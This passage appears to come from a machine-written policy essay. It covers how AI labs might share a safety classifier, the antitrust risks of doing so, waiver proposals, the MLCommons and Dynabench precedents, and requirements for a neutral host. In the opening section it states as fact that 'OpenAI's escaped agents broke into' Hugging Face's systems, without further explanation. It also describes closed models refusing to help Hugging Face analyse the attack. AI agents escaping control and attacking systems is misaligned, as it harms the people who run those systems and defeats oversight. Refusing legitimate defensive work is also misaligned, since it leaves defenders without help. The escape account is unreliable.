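A different group of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has formed to share the tools themselves. Nvidia announced it on 27 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Adobe, Cisco, Cloudflare, Databricks, Hugging Face, IBM, Salesforce and Thinking Machines Lab among the founding partners, along with more than two dozen others. The founders it names do not include any government body, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

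The alliance's mission is to give people who defend computer systems open, highly capable AI tools that they can trust and control. A recent attack on Hugging Face had shown why they might need them. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

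The alliance is closer than SAFA to a shared reference model in one respect, because its members intend to build and distribute software rather than certify one another. A safety classifier would fit that mission, but the alliance's announced purpose is cyber defence, which doesn't commit any member to training on a common reward. The Hugging Face episode also suggests a risk of such a reward. If every developer had trained on a classifier that flagged the analysis of an attack, GLM might have refused as well.

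A common safety reward would most need to influence the three labs' models, but the labs are planning tests rather than such a reward. The alliance wants to share open tools, but its named founders don't include those labs. A shared classifier for leading models would probably need both groups, and an agreement between them would raise antitrust questions.

### Publishing, recommending and agreeing

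Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most others. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that collaborations should be judged by whether they are likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. A shared training tool needn't do any of these, but that depends on the terms of the agreement.

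A company that publishes a reward model on its own initiative has made no agreement with a competitor, so it takes little risk under Section 1. Developers can each download the model for their own reasons, as Apertus's developers did with Skywork's.

An industry body that recommends a tool takes somewhat more legal risk, because its members are competitors acting together. Recommendations are routine in technical standards and usually lawful if members can ignore them. But some members may use the process against a rival, as happened in the boiler and steel-pipe cases.

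An agreement to use the tool restricts companies most, because each gives up an independent decision. It could still be lawful if the safety benefit is real and the restriction is no broader than necessary. The agreement should make the shared model a minimum and leave each company free to do more. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, partly by agreeing that none would install new equipment before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement that no lab would use a stricter classifier than the shared one would invite the same accusation, as would a refusal to sell computing power to developers who hadn't adopted the shared one.

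A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 shows how plaintiffs might attack cooperation on safety. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued on behalf of other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a subscription. Their main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for a coordinated slowdown, and that leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day.

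A shared classifier wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it is further from a classic restriction on output. But if every chatbot began refusing the same harmless medical questions, subscribers could still argue that the companies had jointly lowered the quality of their products and removed the option of switching. The companies could reply that the tool prevented harm and lowered costs. That defence would be stronger if they had measurements showing that the classifier rarely flagged harmless requests.

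The lawsuit also shows that plaintiffs can allege an agreement without a signed contract. Labs that adopt a shared model independently would be wise to record their own reasons and avoid announcing the decision in a series of public promises.

### Would a waiver help?

Companies disagree about whether they need a government waiver to discuss safety with one another. Amodei asked for a narrow one covering certain safety conversations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work need not wait for it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the talks to airlines cooperating on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

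OpenAI's view has some legal support. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether rivals need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One of the answers it offered was that existing antitrust principles are enough. Such an agreement would be harder to defend legally than a shared classifier.

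Felstead warns that uncertainty could still deter companies from lawful cooperation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked regulators for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. It cited Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies a powerful model for defensive work, and quoted a view that the coalition might breach Section 1.

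The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are rewriting their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* wanted safe harbours restored. Under the old safe harbour, the agencies generally did not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20% of the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably exceed that, so a shared model for leading labs would need a safe harbour based on what the companies do together instead of their market share.

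A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff takes that approach. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of 2026. As described, the bill could protect labs that pooled examples of biological or cyber attacks to build a classifier. It is less clear that it would protect labs that promised to train on the result.

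Political support for anything broader looks weak. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These objections mostly concern a coordinated slowdown, so labs that want to share a safety tool would do better to propose it separately.

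### MLCommons and Dynabench

MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, already manages cooperation between competitors under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives some protection to joint research and standards work if participants notify the government. MLCommons first filed in September 2020 and reports changes in its membership. A Department of Justice notice (2022) shows that IEEE, a large engineering association, also files under the Act.

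Successful antitrust plaintiffs in the US can normally recover three times their losses. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* on MLCommons explains that filing under the Act limits them to actual damages in specified circumstances. Filing doesn't legalise an unlawful agreement, and it protects only activities that the participants have disclosed. A group developing a shared classifier could file too, but it would have to describe the project accurately, and it shouldn't assume that a promise to train on the finished classifier counts as joint research.

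Filing also makes the list of members public. A 2022 Department of Justice notice states that membership remained open and names an individual researcher in Beijing among the new members. Open membership is a partial defence against the charge of forming a cartel, since rivals can join. It doesn't guarantee equal influence, because large companies can send more engineers to the meetings where members do the detailed work.

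MLCommons also depends on companies whose products it measures. That conflict of interest is manageable for a speed test that anyone can rerun. It is more serious for a safety grade from a secret judge, and would be more serious still for a reward used to train the members' own models.

Dynabench is a useful precedent for moving a tool out of one company's control. Meta, then called Facebook, launched it in 2020 as a platform where people write examples to fool a model. The examples that succeed are used for harder tests and further training. Meta handed Dynabench to MLCommons in 2022, and the platform later hosted projects from other organisations, including a contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures.

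The maintainer of a shared classifier would need a very similar process, since retraining on old data may leave the classifier's blind spots in place. The handover shows that a company can start such a project quickly and later pass it to a broader group. Google chose to close Perspective rather than hand it over.

But Dynabench was easier to hand over than a shared reference model would be. It collected data and ran tests, and no group of competitors had agreed to train on its output, so moving it didn't require Meta to give up control over how its rivals' products behaved. The owner of a widely used reward model might be much less willing to give up control, so the best time to agree on a handover is before anyone depends on the model.

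### Rules for a credible host

The ten requirements drawn from Perspective's failures describe what a good classifier needs. A host would also have to turn them into commitments that developers could rely on, and each commitment has a drawback.

The host should keep every numbered version available. Storage is cheap, and rescoring can be too. At the price Lee and colleagues paid for a commercial classifier, scoring a million items again would cost about $32, though a large reasoning model would cost far more. The bigger problem is that old versions keep their known weaknesses, so the host should publish those weaknesses and set a date after which companies can no longer cite a version's scores as evidence that a new model is safe.

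Updates should reach every developer, including the company that supplied the base model, on the same day. If the host released a new version every quarter, the average wait to fix a newly discovered blind spot would be about six and a half weeks. Releasing every two weeks would cut the average wait to one week but produce 26 versions a year, and developers would struggle to compare their results. A reasonable compromise is a quarterly schedule with emergency updates for severe harms. The host would still have to pay for new human labels each time, and some developers would have to finish a training run on an outdated version.

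Anyone affected by the classifier's judgments should be able to appeal, including users and developers who don't belong to the host organisation. The boiler code shows why people who work for a competitor of the party appealing should not decide the case. If three reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every appeal, 10,000 appeals a year would require four or five full-time reviewers. Most appeals would contest refusals, because people complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, but someone who receives instructions for a weapon has no reason to report it. To keep appeals from slowly making the classifier too permissive, the host would have to pay people to look for harmful answers that the classifier passes.

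Auditors should see the labellers' instructions, the training data and the held-out evaluator as well as the weights. The host shouldn't be able to choose the auditors or cut their pay after a bad report. Some of this material will be dangerous, because a classifier for biological weapons has to learn from examples of harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure for evaluations: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details. A shared model could use the same levels, but the host would have to pay for security and cleared staff, and the public would have to trust auditors who couldn't publish everything they found.

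The host also needs a plan for closing. It should give at least a year's notice, publish the weights under a licence that nobody can revoke, and leave the training data and code with a second institution that can legally hold them. Developers should also be free to leave and keep the versions they already use. A host that spends $10 million a year would need roughly that much in reserve to give a year's notice if a major funder left, though its members would probably rather spend the money on new labels.
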